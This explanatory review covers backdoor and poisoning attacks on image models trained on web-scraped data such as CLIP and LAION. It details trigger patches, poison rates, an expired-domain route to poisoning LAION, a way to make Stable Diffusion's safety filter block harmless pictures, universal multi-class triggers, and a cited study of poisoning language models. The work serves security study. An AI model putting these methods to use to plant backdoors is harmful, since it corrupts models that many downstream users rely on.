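# Backdoors in web-scraped image datasets, and why models trained on them are seldom retrained

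## Image classifiers, scraped datasets and backdoors

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that makes the classifier return an answer an attacker chose in advance when a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in the picture. The classifier otherwise performs as well as any other, so its owner has no obvious reason to look for a fault. An attacker can plant a backdoor without breaking into anybody's computer, because large image models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of pictures that programs gather from the public web, where anyone can post pictures.

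### Learning from labels and from captions

The older way to build a classifier is supervised training. A developer starts with a training set of correctly labelled pictures and a function $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is a picture, written as a list of pixel values, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The function gives a probability to each class on a fixed list, and the most probable class is the answer. A loss function measures how far the answers are from the labels. Training searches for the $\theta$ with the smallest total loss, usually by going through the pictures in small random batches and adjusting $\theta$ slightly after each batch. Pictures that the model gets badly wrong tend to change $\theta$ most. The developer then measures accuracy on a validation set of labelled pictures that were not used in training.

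*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) cites an estimate of several million dollars for labelling ImageNet, a standard benchmark set, by hand, and those labels cover just 1,000 classes. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI did without hand labels in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They collected 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text, and used them to train a model called CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training).

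CLIP has two encoders. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Training pulls the embedding of each picture towards that of its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions in the batch. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, write the loss for a batch of $N$ pairs as

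$$
-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z^x_j,z^t_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z^x_j,z^t_k)/\tau)}\;-\;\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z^x_k,z^t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z^x_j,z^t_k)/\tau)}
$$

where $z^x_j$ is the embedding of the $j$-th picture and $z^t_k$ that of the $k$-th caption. The function $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity; in CLIP it is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which equals 1 when they point the same way. The temperature $\tau$ is one more number that training adjusts, and the smaller it is, the more a slight difference in similarity counts. Each fraction in the first sum is the probability of picking picture $j$'s own caption out of the $N$ captions in the batch. The second sum runs the other way, from caption to picture. Radford and colleagues set $N$ at 32,768, so every batch contained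 more than a billion wrong pairings to push apart.

Nothing in the formula tests whether a caption is true. A pair counts as correct because somebody published the picture and the text together.

People use a finished CLIP model in two main ways. The first, zero-shot classification, needs no further training. The user writes a short description of each class ("a photo of a dog"), runs the descriptions through the text encoder, and gives a new picture the class whose description has the nearest embedding. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a supervised network, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training pictures. The second is a linear probe, in which the user keeps the image encoder fixed and trains a simple classifier on its embeddings, using a modest set of labelled pictures for the task. Both methods use the image encoder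 unchanged, so the user inherits whatever it has learned.

The dependence on unchecked captions continued after CLIP, though later models changed the details. SigLIP, for example, scores each image-caption pairing separately, whereas CLIP compares it with the rest of the batch. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) describes most of the work since CLIP as refining the data, losses or architecture around the same pair of encoders. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) calls this kind of training on noisy web pairs the dominant way to learn reusable image representations.

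### From the web to a released model

Hand annotation could not have produced datasets of this size. According to *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), the hand-annotated datasets MS-COCO and Visual Genome hold about 330,000 examples and 5 million examples respectively. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million, and Google later trained BASIC on 6.6 billion. OpenAI released the CLIP models but kept the training pictures private, and LAION, the organisation behind LAION-5B, set out to build a public equivalent.

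LAION built the dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes a snapshot of some 3 billion web pages about once a month. LAION's software searched the pages for images with alt text, the description that a page's author writes for readers who cannot see the picture. It downloaded the images and discarded very small files and very short texts. It then used one of OpenAI's CLIP models, which had been trained on a different scraped dataset, to measure the similarity between each remaining image and its text. It dropped pairs that scored below 0.28 (0.26 for languages other than English). That step removed around 90% of 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs.

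LAION published the dataset as a list of web addresses and captions, with some measurements attached, and left each user to download the pictures, so the image at an address can change after LAION has viewed it. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) puts the cleaned successor, Re-LAION-5B, at about 5.5 billion pairs. LAION released it after links to suspected child abuse material were found in the original.

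A maintainer, here LAION, compiles the list. A trainer downloads the pictures and trains a model on them. A releaser, often the same organisation as the trainer, puts the finished parameters online, and any number of people then reuse them, since hardly anyone trains a large image model twice. The maintainer can check the pictures as they were on one day, the trainer can check the copies it downloaded, and someone who downloads the finished model may have no pictures to check. For example, nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP. Schuhmann and colleagues warned that LAION-5B was not a finished product and recommended it for academic research only, but the same paper lists Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, among the models trained on it.

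### A patch that means "banana"

Suppose an attacker controls 100 of the million captioned pictures in a dataset. Those 100 show ordinary things, such as a bus or a kitchen, but each has the same small checkerboard square in one corner and a caption about a banana. The square is the trigger, and "banana" is the target class, the wrong answer the attacker wants the model to give. The poison rate, the share of the training set that is poisoned, is 100 in a million, or 0.01%.

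During training, the model is given a picture of a bus labelled "banana", and nothing about the bus predicts that label. The square is the only thing these 100 pictures share that almost no other picture has, so the easiest way to reduce the loss on them is to treat the square as a sign of bananas. If that happens, the model will also classify other pictures containing the square as bananas, including ones the attacker has never seen.

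Two numbers describe the outcome. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test pictures that the model assigns to the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it as

$$
\Pr\left[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]
$$

where $T$ is the operation that adds the trigger to a picture $x$ and $y$ is the picture's true label. The condition on the right leaves out pictures that really do show the target. If 20 of 1,000 test pictures contain bananas, the tester pastes the square on the other 980, and if 882 of those come back as "banana" the attack success rate is 90%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on the same 1,000 pictures without the square. A successful attacker leaves it where it was. That is why an ordinary validation test passes a model with a backdoor: no picture in the validation set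 carries the trigger.

The example is an altered-label attack (many papers say "dirty-label"), because the captions are false. In a dataset labelled by hand, false labels make the attack easier to detect. Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 of 50,000 training pictures, then trained a separate classifier on 1,024 pictures known to be clean and used it to rank the whole set by loss. About 20 of the 300 pictures with the highest loss were poisoned, or one in 15, compared with one in 500 in the whole set. A person looking through those 300 would see several plainly mislabelled pictures with the same odd mark in the corner.

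In a clean-label attack, the poisoned pictures keep their true labels. For CLIP, as Huang and colleagues point out, this means adding the trigger to pictures whose captions already name the target. If the target is "banana", for example, the attacker adds a square to the corner of real banana photographs. Adding the trigger alone works badly, because the model can recognise the object without it. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger only on correctly labelled pictures, just one class passed 50% attack success, even at 25% poisoning. They got around this by distorting the pictures slightly, so that a person still saw the right object but the model had trouble recognising it and relied on the trigger.

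Clean-label attacks are stealthier, but *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) observes that they generally need a higher poison rate and still succeed less often. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that comparing labels with pictures suits altered-label poison but can miss the clean-label kind. The distinction is somewhat less clear for web captions. Alt text often fits its picture loosely, so a false caption stands out less than a false label would in ImageNet, although a similarity filter like LAION's should remove the crudest mismatches.

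### What the attacker controls

In the usual threat model for scraped data, the attacker can only alter or add some of the training images and their captions. The attacker cannot change the training code or influence what happens after training. Carlini and Terzis assume, for example, that someone who poisons a CLIP model cannot see or influence the data on which a later user trains a linear probe. The defender runs the training but, in the version that Huang and colleagues use, does not know the poison rate, the trigger, the target class or which pairs are poisoned.

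Huang and colleagues separate this from training manipulation, where the attacker also changes the training objective and then offers the model for download. Training manipulation is a risk for anyone who downloads a stranger's model, but a trainer who trusts its own staff can set it aside.

Papers differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Turner and colleagues assume full knowledge of the architecture and training procedure, reasoning that most developers use standard ones. That seems the safer assumption for CLIP, whose training recipe is public and has open-source implementations.

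Targeted poisoning is easy to confuse with a backdoor because it also works through the training data. However, it makes the model misclassify one particular image and uses no trigger, so a defender who looks for a recurring pattern will not find one. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that an attacker can do this without controlling the labels.

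An attacker can make an adversarial example without access to the training data. They make a small change to an input, often too small to see, that causes an honestly trained model to misclassify it. Cleaning the dataset does not prevent this. The attacker has to search for a change that fools the model, whereas someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger, such as a yellow sticker or a cartoon, and teach the model to respond to it.

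### The first backdoored image models

*BadNets*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, introduced the backdoor attack, first in a short workshop paper in 2017 and then in a longer version. The attacker in *BadNets* is either a cloud company that trains the network for a user or someone who uploads a finished network for others to download, rather than someone who plants images in a scraped dataset.

Their simplest experiment used handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another. With the pixel present, the networks failed to give the attacker's chosen answer for at most 0.09% of digits. Without it, they misclassified 0.45% to 0.67% of digits, against 0.5% for a network without a backdoor. They then trained a detector of US traffic signs to read a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit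 sign, which it did for about 90% of stop signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor persists when a model is reused. They kept the early layers of a backdoored US sign detector and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs. The new model correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% of those with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a model built from a clean US detector. The backdoor persisted in a weaker form, making the new model more likely to misclassify signs with the trigger.

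Although these attackers controlled the whole training process, they worked mainly by adding pictures with false labels, and they needed many. In the digit experiments, the smallest share of backdoored pictures for which they plotted results was 10% of the training set, which is more than any outsider could supply for a web-sized dataset. In some runs they also had to change the training settings.

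*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an attacker who knows neither the model nor the training set and can only add a few pictures. The attack was tested on a face-recognition system with a dataset of around 600,000 images of 1,283 people, using a pair of glasses as the trigger. After 57 pictures of faces wearing the glasses were added, all labelled as the target person, the system identified about 90% of test faces in those glasses as the target. Its accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning, and other glasses did not activate the backdoor.

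The results were less consistent with real people wearing real glasses. Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles each. For two of them in sunglasses, the attack worked on every photograph after 40 poisoned pictures, but for the others it still failed on some after 200. They also tested a simple defence against two attacks. It discarded the 5% of training pictures furthest from the average image, but removed none of the poisoned ones.

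Fifty-seven pictures in 600,000 is a poison rate of about 0.01%, the rate at which Carlini and Terzis later backdoored CLIP. That percentage understates how concentrated the poison was. The face set averaged about 470 pictures per person, so the 57 would have made up roughly a tenth of the pictures under a typical target's name.

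## How few poisoned images are enough

A face-recognition network trained on a picture with a false name can fit that example only by associating the picture with the name. CLIP has separate encoders for images and text, so it can fit a false caption in more than one way, and some of those ways don't help an attacker. Carlini and Terzis designed their attack to account for this, then measured how many poisoned pairs it needed.

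### Why the captions vary

The attack starts with a word that later users are likely to put in a class description, such as "basketball". Carlini and Terzis searched the training set for captions containing the word and kept them as a caption set $C$. Some were misleading, like one about a hoop with no net, but most did describe basketball, and the attack worked despite the others. For each poisoned pair they took a different picture $x_i$, pasted a small checkerboard on it and gave it a caption from the set:

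$$
P=\{(T(x_i),c_i)\;:\;c_i\in C\}
$$

Here $T$ is again the operation that adds the trigger. They added $P$ to the training set and trained CLIP as usual.

Suppose one of these pairs is an image of a kitchen with the checkerboard in a corner and a caption about a player attempting a dunk. Training can bring the two embeddings closer by changing the image encoder, so that the image lands among texts about basketball. It can also change the text encoder, so that the caption lands among images of kitchens, or change both a little. The attacker needs the image encoder to change, because the user will later write the class descriptions and the attacker can supply only an image.

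If every poisoned pair had the same caption, the model could easily fit them all by moving the embedding of that one sentence. With hundreds of different captions, the text encoder would have to change its response to hundreds of sentences, many of them similar to captions of real basketball pictures. Carlini and Terzis expect training to change the image encoder instead, since it only has to learn to associate the checkerboard with basketball. That is plausible, and the attack works, but their ablations (experiments that change one setting at a time) don't include a run with a single repeated caption, so it is unclear how much varying the captions helps.

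### Three hundred images in three million

Carlini and Terzis ran the attack on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web pictures, with a ResNet-50 as the image encoder. The checkerboard covered 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture, about half a percent of the area, and was always in the upper left corner. With 300 poisoned images, 0.01% of the dataset, the attack succeeded 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy on clean pictures.

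They trained 32 models for each setting, because results vary from one training run to the next and each model could hold only one backdoor. Three poison rates meant 96 models at roughly 100 GPU-hours each, or close to 10,000 hours on a single graphics processor. (The text gives the lowest of the three rates as 0.0005%, which would be 15 images. The graph starts at 150 images, or 0.005%, so the smaller figure is probably a misprint.)

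Carlini and Terzis compare their result with clean-label attacks on supervised classifiers, which needed to poison about 1% of the training data on average. They estimate that an attacker would have to modify a million of CLIP's training images at such rates, which they dismiss as unrealistic. The comparison somewhat overstates the new attack's advantage, because false captions make the attacker's job easier. Chen and colleagues' glasses attack also used false labels, and it needed no higher a rate than the new attack. The bigger change is that nobody reads the captions in a web scrape, while someone is in charge of the names in a face dataset.

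In some cases the backdoor worked in zero-shot classification but not in a linear probe on the same model, whereas targeted poisoning always succeeded in both or failed in both. Carlini and Terzis don't explain the difference. Until someone does, a linear probe that the trigger doesn't affect is weak evidence that a released encoder is clean.

### The backdoor z-score

At 32 models per setting, Carlini and Terzis could not afford to vary much else. They therefore devised a measure with less random variation, the backdoor z-score, and trained eight models per setting for the remaining experiments. The score compares how similar pictures look to the encoder with and without the trigger:

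$$
z=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{u,v}\big[\mathrm{sim}(e(T(u)),e(T(v)))\big]-\operatorname{mean}_{u,v}\big[\mathrm{sim}(e(u),e(v))\big]}{\operatorname{sd}_{u,v}\big[\mathrm{sim}(e(u),e(v))\big]}
$$

where $u$ and $v$ are pictures drawn from a dataset and $e(u)$ is the image encoder's embedding of $u$. In a model with a 0.01% poison rate, two ordinary pictures typically had a similarity of 0.1. Adding the checkerboard to both raised it to 0.78, about five standard deviations higher, so $z$ was about 5. (The paper prints the variance in the denominator. Taken literally, that would give about 37 here, so the formula above uses the standard deviation.)

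The score $z$ can stand in for attack success because the chance of two pictures getting the same class rises exponentially with their similarity. It is an imperfect substitute, since a high score means that pictures with the trigger have clustered together, and in principle they could cluster away from the target class. The results below therefore describe how firmly a model learned the trigger, and attack success only indirectly.

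With 75 poisoned images, a 2-by-2-pixel patch had no useful effect. The attack began to work at 4 by 4, or 16 of about 50,000 pixels, and became more effective as the patch grew to 16 by 16. A 32-by-32 patch did no better and may have done slightly worse. A reviewer skimming thumbnails is very unlikely to notice the smallest patches that work.

Carlini and Terzis expected a patch to be easier to learn if it was always in the same corner. This was true with 75 poisoned images, where the fixed patch scored 2.5 and patches at random positions scored almost zero. Adding more poisoned images helped the fixed patch only marginally but made the random one far more effective, and above about 300 images random placement was the stronger attack. Random placement also produced a backdoor that worked wherever the patch appeared in a test picture. A fixed patch was less effective when it appeared in a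 different position in the test picture, so a tester who tries a suspected trigger in only one position could miss it.

**Model size.** An image model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor. At 5 million, results varied widely, with one run scoring 5.4 and another 0.3. At 30 million, every run scored between 5.1 and 5.9. The larger models were also more accurate, so added capacity seems to help the attacker as well as the trainer, at least up to 30 million parameters, the largest size tested.

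### Count or share

Papers usually express the number of images an attacker can poison as a share of the training set. A larger dataset is safer if the attack's success depends on that share, because the attacker has to control more images, but adding clean images gives no protection if success depends on the absolute number of poisoned ones.

Carlini and Terzis tested whether a larger training set weakens a backdoor by keeping the number of poisoned images fixed and changing the size of the set. With 300 poisoned images, the z-score measuring the backdoor's strength stayed roughly constant from 50,000 training images to 3 million, although the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it stayed roughly constant up to a million training images and then dropped.

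| Training images | 75 poisoned images | 300 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0075%, attack holds | 0.03%, attack holds |
| 2 million | 0.00375%, attack weakens | 0.015%, attack holds |
| 3 million | 0.0025%, attack weakens | 0.01%, attack holds |

There seems to be a threshold, somewhere between 75 and 300 poisoned images, above which the dataset can grow without weakening the attack.

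The figures fit the opposite explanation equally well: the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned images, not their number. The attack with 75 images remained effective at a share of 0.0075% and weakened at 0.00375%. If the share matters, the limit lies between those two values, and an attack with 300 images should start to weaken once the training set reaches somewhere between 4 million and 8 million images. The experiment ended at 3 million, which was too few to distinguish the two explanations.

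The two estimates are very far apart for a dataset the size of CLIP's. If the attack depends on the number of poisoned images, about 300 would be enough among 400 million, a share of 0.000075%. If it depends on their share of the dataset and the attacker needs 0.01%, that is $400{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 40{,}000$ images. Carlini and Terzis tested neither number, and neither did any of the later image studies discussed here. Both are therefore guesses, about equally well supported, and 300 is the more cautious one to assume when assessing a web-scale dataset.

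The share of poisoned images in a training set doesn't by itself predict whether an attack will succeed. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) re-ran several published attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They held the poison rate at 1% and varied the size of the training set. Turner and colleagues' clean-label backdoor succeeded 4% of the time with 200 poisoned images in 20,000, 30% with 300 in 30,000 and 92% with 500 in 50,000. The success rate of a targeted attack called convex polytope fell from 100% with 5 poisoned images in 500 to 26% with 500 in 50,000. These runs don't isolate the effect of the number of poisoned images, because a smaller training set also produces a weaker classifier, and the two attacks are unlikely to follow the same rule.

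The best evidence on how many poisoned samples an attack needs comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on every model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

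The figure of 250 poisoned documents for language models does not carry over to images. A language model learns from every word in a document, whereas a poisoned image gives CLIP only one picture and one caption. The language model also trains directly on the output the attacker wants. An attacker on CLIP has to shift an embedding and hope that it ends up closest to whatever description a user later types.

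The general pattern might carry over, but the experiments differed in how they changed scale. Souly and colleagues gave their larger models more text, so model and dataset grew together, while Carlini and Terzis changed the size of the dataset and kept the model the same. In Carlini and Terzis's other experiments, larger models learned the trigger more reliably, so a larger model might compensate for a smaller proportion of poisoned images. Developers tend to increase model and dataset size together, which would make the number of poisoned images needed more likely to stay roughly constant in practice than the 3-million-image experiments suggest. Nobody seems to have tested this with a backdoor in CLIP.

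### One model trained on 400 million pairs

The closest thing to a test at that scale used targeted poisoning, with no trigger. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) assumed an attacker who buys expired domains to control some of the web addresses in a dataset. This attacker can change the images at those addresses but not the captions, which are fixed in the published list. To simulate the attack, the researchers replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B with about 400 million image-caption pairs, and trained one CLIP model on the result.

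In one experiment, researchers picked ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they found 1,000 image-caption pairs whose captions contained the class name, such as "apple", and whose images were hosted on domains that were for sale. They then replaced those images with copies of a single unrelated picture. Each set of 1,000 images was 0.00025% of the dataset. After training, the model's zero-shot classification assigned the attacker's chosen class to six of the ten pictures.

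The second aim was to make the safety filter that comes with Stable Diffusion block harmless pictures. The filter compares a picture's CLIP embedding with those of a list of forbidden concepts. Carlini and colleagues chose ten harmless pictures and used each to replace 1,000 images that LAION's metadata had marked as unsafe. The success rate is above 90% in the main text and 90% in the appendix, which presumably means nine of the ten pictures.

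All twenty attacks targeted the same model, because training a second one would have cost too much. The percentages are therefore rough. Even if the ten attempts were independent, six successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and attempts that share a model may not be independent.

The trial removed one objection to the 2021 work, which had assumed that the attacker could write the captions. A thousand existing captions that mention apples are varied, so the attacker doesn't have to arrange that variety, as Carlini and Terzis did. In principle, the attacker could also use this method with a trigger, by serving a different picture with a checkerboard at each of the thousand addresses.

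The LAION trial tested targeted poisoning, so it doesn't prove that 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, are enough to plant a backdoor. The model saw each target picture 1,000 times in every pass through the data and made 32 passes, so it had ample opportunity to memorise the picture. A backdoor has to work on pictures the model has never seen. In the experiments on 3 million images, Carlini and Terzis achieved 40% success at targeted poisoning with three poisoned images, but needed 300 to reach 50% with a backdoor.

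The trial also does little to show how success depends on the number of poisoned images or their share of the dataset. The attacker used over 300 times as many images as in the three-image attack, in a dataset over 100 times as large, and succeeded somewhat more often. Carlini and colleagues did not try 3 or 30 images, so those might have worked too. Another comparison, from 2021, is weak evidence that larger datasets are harder to poison. Poisoning 15 images in a different dataset of 15 million succeeded 20% of the time, half the rate for three in 3 million, although the share was the same.

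### Attacks that fell apart under ordinary training

All such numbers deserved scepticism in 2021. Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt four well-known attacks in their original settings, and all four worked. They then trained the networks the way most developers do, with normalised data, a standard optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters after each batch) and data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images.

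| Attack | Aim | Original setting | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (Shafahi and colleagues) | One picture | 92% | 51% |
| Convex polytope | One picture | 88% | 12% |
| Clean-label backdoor (Turner and colleagues) | Any picture with the trigger | 86% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Any picture with the trigger | 69% | 11% |

Other small changes caused similar drops in success. The hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate fell from 69% to 18% on a more common type of network. The clean-label backdoor's fell from 86% to 2% when it used the hidden-trigger attack's patch. The two attacks succeeded 1.0% and 2.7% of the time on average in a standard benchmark that trained a network from scratch on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. That poison rate was 100 times the one Carlini and Terzis used.

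Witches' Brew, a newer targeted attack, succeeded 26% of the time on the same benchmark, and Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that some of the recent methods deserved concern. They also doubted that an attacker could control much of a dataset. Even someone who controlled a tenth of one class in a 1,000-class dataset would control only 0.01% of the whole, they noted, far below the poisoning rates in the literature.

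Carlini and Terzis backdoored CLIP at exactly that rate. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the benchmark covers attacks that leave the labels true and try to keep the changes hard to see. These attacks rely on faint distortions computed for a particular network, which a different network or a random crop can spoil. A checkerboard with a false caption is much cruder and requires no such computation, so less can go wrong.

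Later results support this explanation. Huang and colleagues trained their CLIP models with the usual augmentation, and the checkerboard still worked. Their clean-label version was less reliable. At a poison rate of 0.07%, it succeeded 95.0% of the time with one image encoder and 19.0% with another.

### Fifty percent or a hundred

Huang and colleagues repeated the 2021 attack on Conceptual Captions because they needed backdoored models to test a detector. With a ResNet-50, a 16-by-16 patch and a poison rate of 0.01%, the attack succeeded 100% of the time, and they write in their abstract that this rate is enough for almost perfect success. In 2021, the attack had succeeded 50% of the time at the same rate. They also used fewer poisoned images, about 230, because many of the addresses in the dataset had stopped working, which left 2.3 million pairs.

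Several differences could explain the gap, and no experiment has tested them separately. The captions are the most likely cause. Carlini and Terzis took their backdoor captions only from the training data, to avoid assuming that the attacker knew how users would word their class descriptions. Huang and colleagues used templates such as "a photo of a banana", which are also used to describe classes in zero-shot classification. Their model therefore learned to match the poisoned images to almost the same text that was used in the test.

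The choice of target may also have mattered. Huang and colleagues always used "banana", partly because the word is common in the dataset, whereas the 2021 protocol drew target classes at random from ImageNet, and some of those are presumably rare in web captions. The two teams also used different optimisers, and the later team's learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) was 0.001, five times the earlier team's 0.0002.

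The 50% figure also has more evidence behind it, because it comes from 32 models. Huang and colleagues reported using 1,800 GPU-hours for 18 combinations of attack and encoder, at about 100 hours per model, which is enough for only one model each. Their attack did work on other datasets. At the same 0.01%, it succeeded 100% of the time on Conceptual 12M, which has up to 12 million pairs, and 96.9% of the time on a third dataset, RedCaps. Since they kept the share constant, the number of poisoned images rose with the size of the dataset, so these runs can't show whether 230 would have been enough for the larger ones.

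All of these models are weak by current standards. The poisoned ResNet-50 had a zero-shot accuracy of 17.0% on ImageNet, and the one trained on Conceptual 12M reached 27.1%, compared with 76.2% for OpenAI's CLIP. The attack still worked at the higher accuracy of 27.1%, though a model that recognizes ordinary objects better might rely less on a checkerboard.

The type of encoder mattered more than the dataset. Huang and colleagues also tested ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides an image into squares and relates them to one another. For most triggers, they ran a coarse search for the lowest poison rate that gave a high success rate.

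| Trigger | Poison rate | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | 0.01% (ResNet-50), 0.1% (ViT-B/16) | 100% | 99.8% |
| Checkerboard, true captions | 0.07% | 95.0% | 19.0% |
| Faint overlay of another picture | 0.1% | 75.9% | 95.8% |
| Periodic pattern | 0.1% | 67.3% | 82.9% |
| Colour filter | 0.1% | 78.7% | 41.4% |
| Slight warping | 0.1% | 83.8% | 12.2% |

The reported poison rate for the checkerboard patch was 0.1% on the vision transformer, ten times the rate on the other encoder. There is no reported result for the patch at 0.01% on the transformer, ViT-B/16, so it may have failed there or only worked less well. ViT-B/16 is the larger of the two encoders, so the 2021 finding that bigger models are easier to backdoor does not extend from one design to another. Targeted poisoning at 0.01% succeeded on both encoders, so the transformer is not simply better at ignoring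 poison. The difficulty seems to be in learning a trigger that works on new pictures. If the outcome depends on the share of images that are poisoned, and a vision transformer does need 0.1%, an attacker would have to control 400,000 images in a dataset of 400 million.

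## Backdoors that reach every class

The backdoors described so far have one target class, which the attacker has to choose before anyone trains the model. This choice is hard because many people reuse the same large model, and someone who poisons web images can't know what they will use it for. For example, a backdoor aimed at "banana" is useless against a user who only sorts traffic signs.

Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, describe a backdoor that can make a model misclassify an image of any class as any other class. The attacker selects the target class later, by selecting the trigger. The attack worked on most classes with two poisoned images per class. Schneider and colleagues estimate that a single-target attack needs hundreds of poisoned images, so running a separate one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would mean poisoning more than 10%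 of the training set.

### One code for all the classes

Take a classifier with eight classes, and give each class a three-bit code by asking three questions about it.

| Class | Animal? | On land? | Large? | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 111 |
| Mouse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 110 |
| Whale | 1 | 0 | 1 | 101 |
| Goldfish | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Lorry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 011 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 010 |
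| Ferry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 001 |
| Canoe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 000 |

Each class has a three-bit code, and its trigger is that code drawn as a row of squares, black for 1 and white for 0. The attacker takes eight unrelated pictures, pastes a different code on each and labels each picture with the class its code stands for. The four pictures with a black first square are all labeled as animals, which gives the model four examples, each from a different class, of what that square means. With eight unrelated triggers, it would get only one example of each, and nothing it learned about the horse trigger would help with the whale trigger. With the code, the horse, mouse and goldfish pictures already teach it most of what it needs to associate black-white-black with "whale".

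The advantage grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, 30 squares and 2,000 poisoned images, each square is black in roughly 1,000 images if its question divides the classes about evenly. If each class had its own unrelated trigger instead, each trigger would appear in only two images.

In the real attack nobody writes the questions. The attacker can't see the victim's model, so they use a surrogate, a public classifier that stands in for it. They run 25 pictures of each class through the surrogate and collect the embeddings. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the 30 directions that best separate the classes. If $M_{y,i}$ is the average position of class $y$ along direction $i$, and there are $K$ classes, bit $i$ of the code for $y$ is

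$$
b_i(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M_{y,i}>\frac{1}{K}\sum_{y'}M_{y',i}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

Each bit records whether the class lies above or below the average of all classes along one direction, so classes that the surrogate represents similarly get similar codes.

Schneider and colleagues tried two ways of drawing the code, both visible to the eye. The first, a patch, is a black-and-white grid in the top left corner that uses 8 by 8 pixels for each bit and covers 3.8% of the picture. The second, an overlay, divides the whole picture into 30 rectangles and tints each with one of two colours.

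Thirty bits allow more than a billion codes, but two similar classes can still share one. In the table above, a shark would also be 101, so no trigger could specify which of the two classes the attacker wanted. Schneider and colleagues say this is why their attack stopped short of 100%, even with plenty of poisoned images. Longer codes would separate more classes, but the model would need more images to learn them.

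### Against a thousand separate triggers

For comparison, Schneider and colleagues also built the obvious attack, which gives every class its own random pattern of the same size and in the same position. They trained a ResNet-18, a small supervised network, on ImageNet's 1.28 million images for up to 90 passes through the data. The attack success rate below is the average over all 1,000 target classes, so a model unaffected by the triggers would score about 0.1%.

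| Poisoned images | Poison rate | Shared code, patch | Separate patches | Shared code, overlay | Separate overlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 80.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.39% | 95.5% | 2.1% | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| 8,000 | 0.62% | 95.7% | 100% | 92.9% | 0.1% |

Clean accuracy did not suffer. It was 68.9% for the models with the patch backdoor and 68.5% for a model trained on clean data.

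The shared code works much better at two poisoned images per class, but the separate patches work better at eight. This casts doubt on the paper's starting assumption that separate attacks would require poisoning more than 10% of the dataset, because eight images per class is 8,000 images, or 0.62%. Either a single class needs far fewer poisoned images than the hundreds usually quoted, or the separate patches somehow made one another more effective. Schneider and colleagues did not test eight images for one class alone, which would have shown which explanation was right.

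The model learned the separate patches only after about 70 passes through the data, when it had begun to memorise its training pictures. A developer who stopped training a little early would have avoided that backdoor without knowing it was there. The model learned the shared code gradually throughout training, so stopping early enough to avoid it would also have considerably lowered accuracy on clean images.

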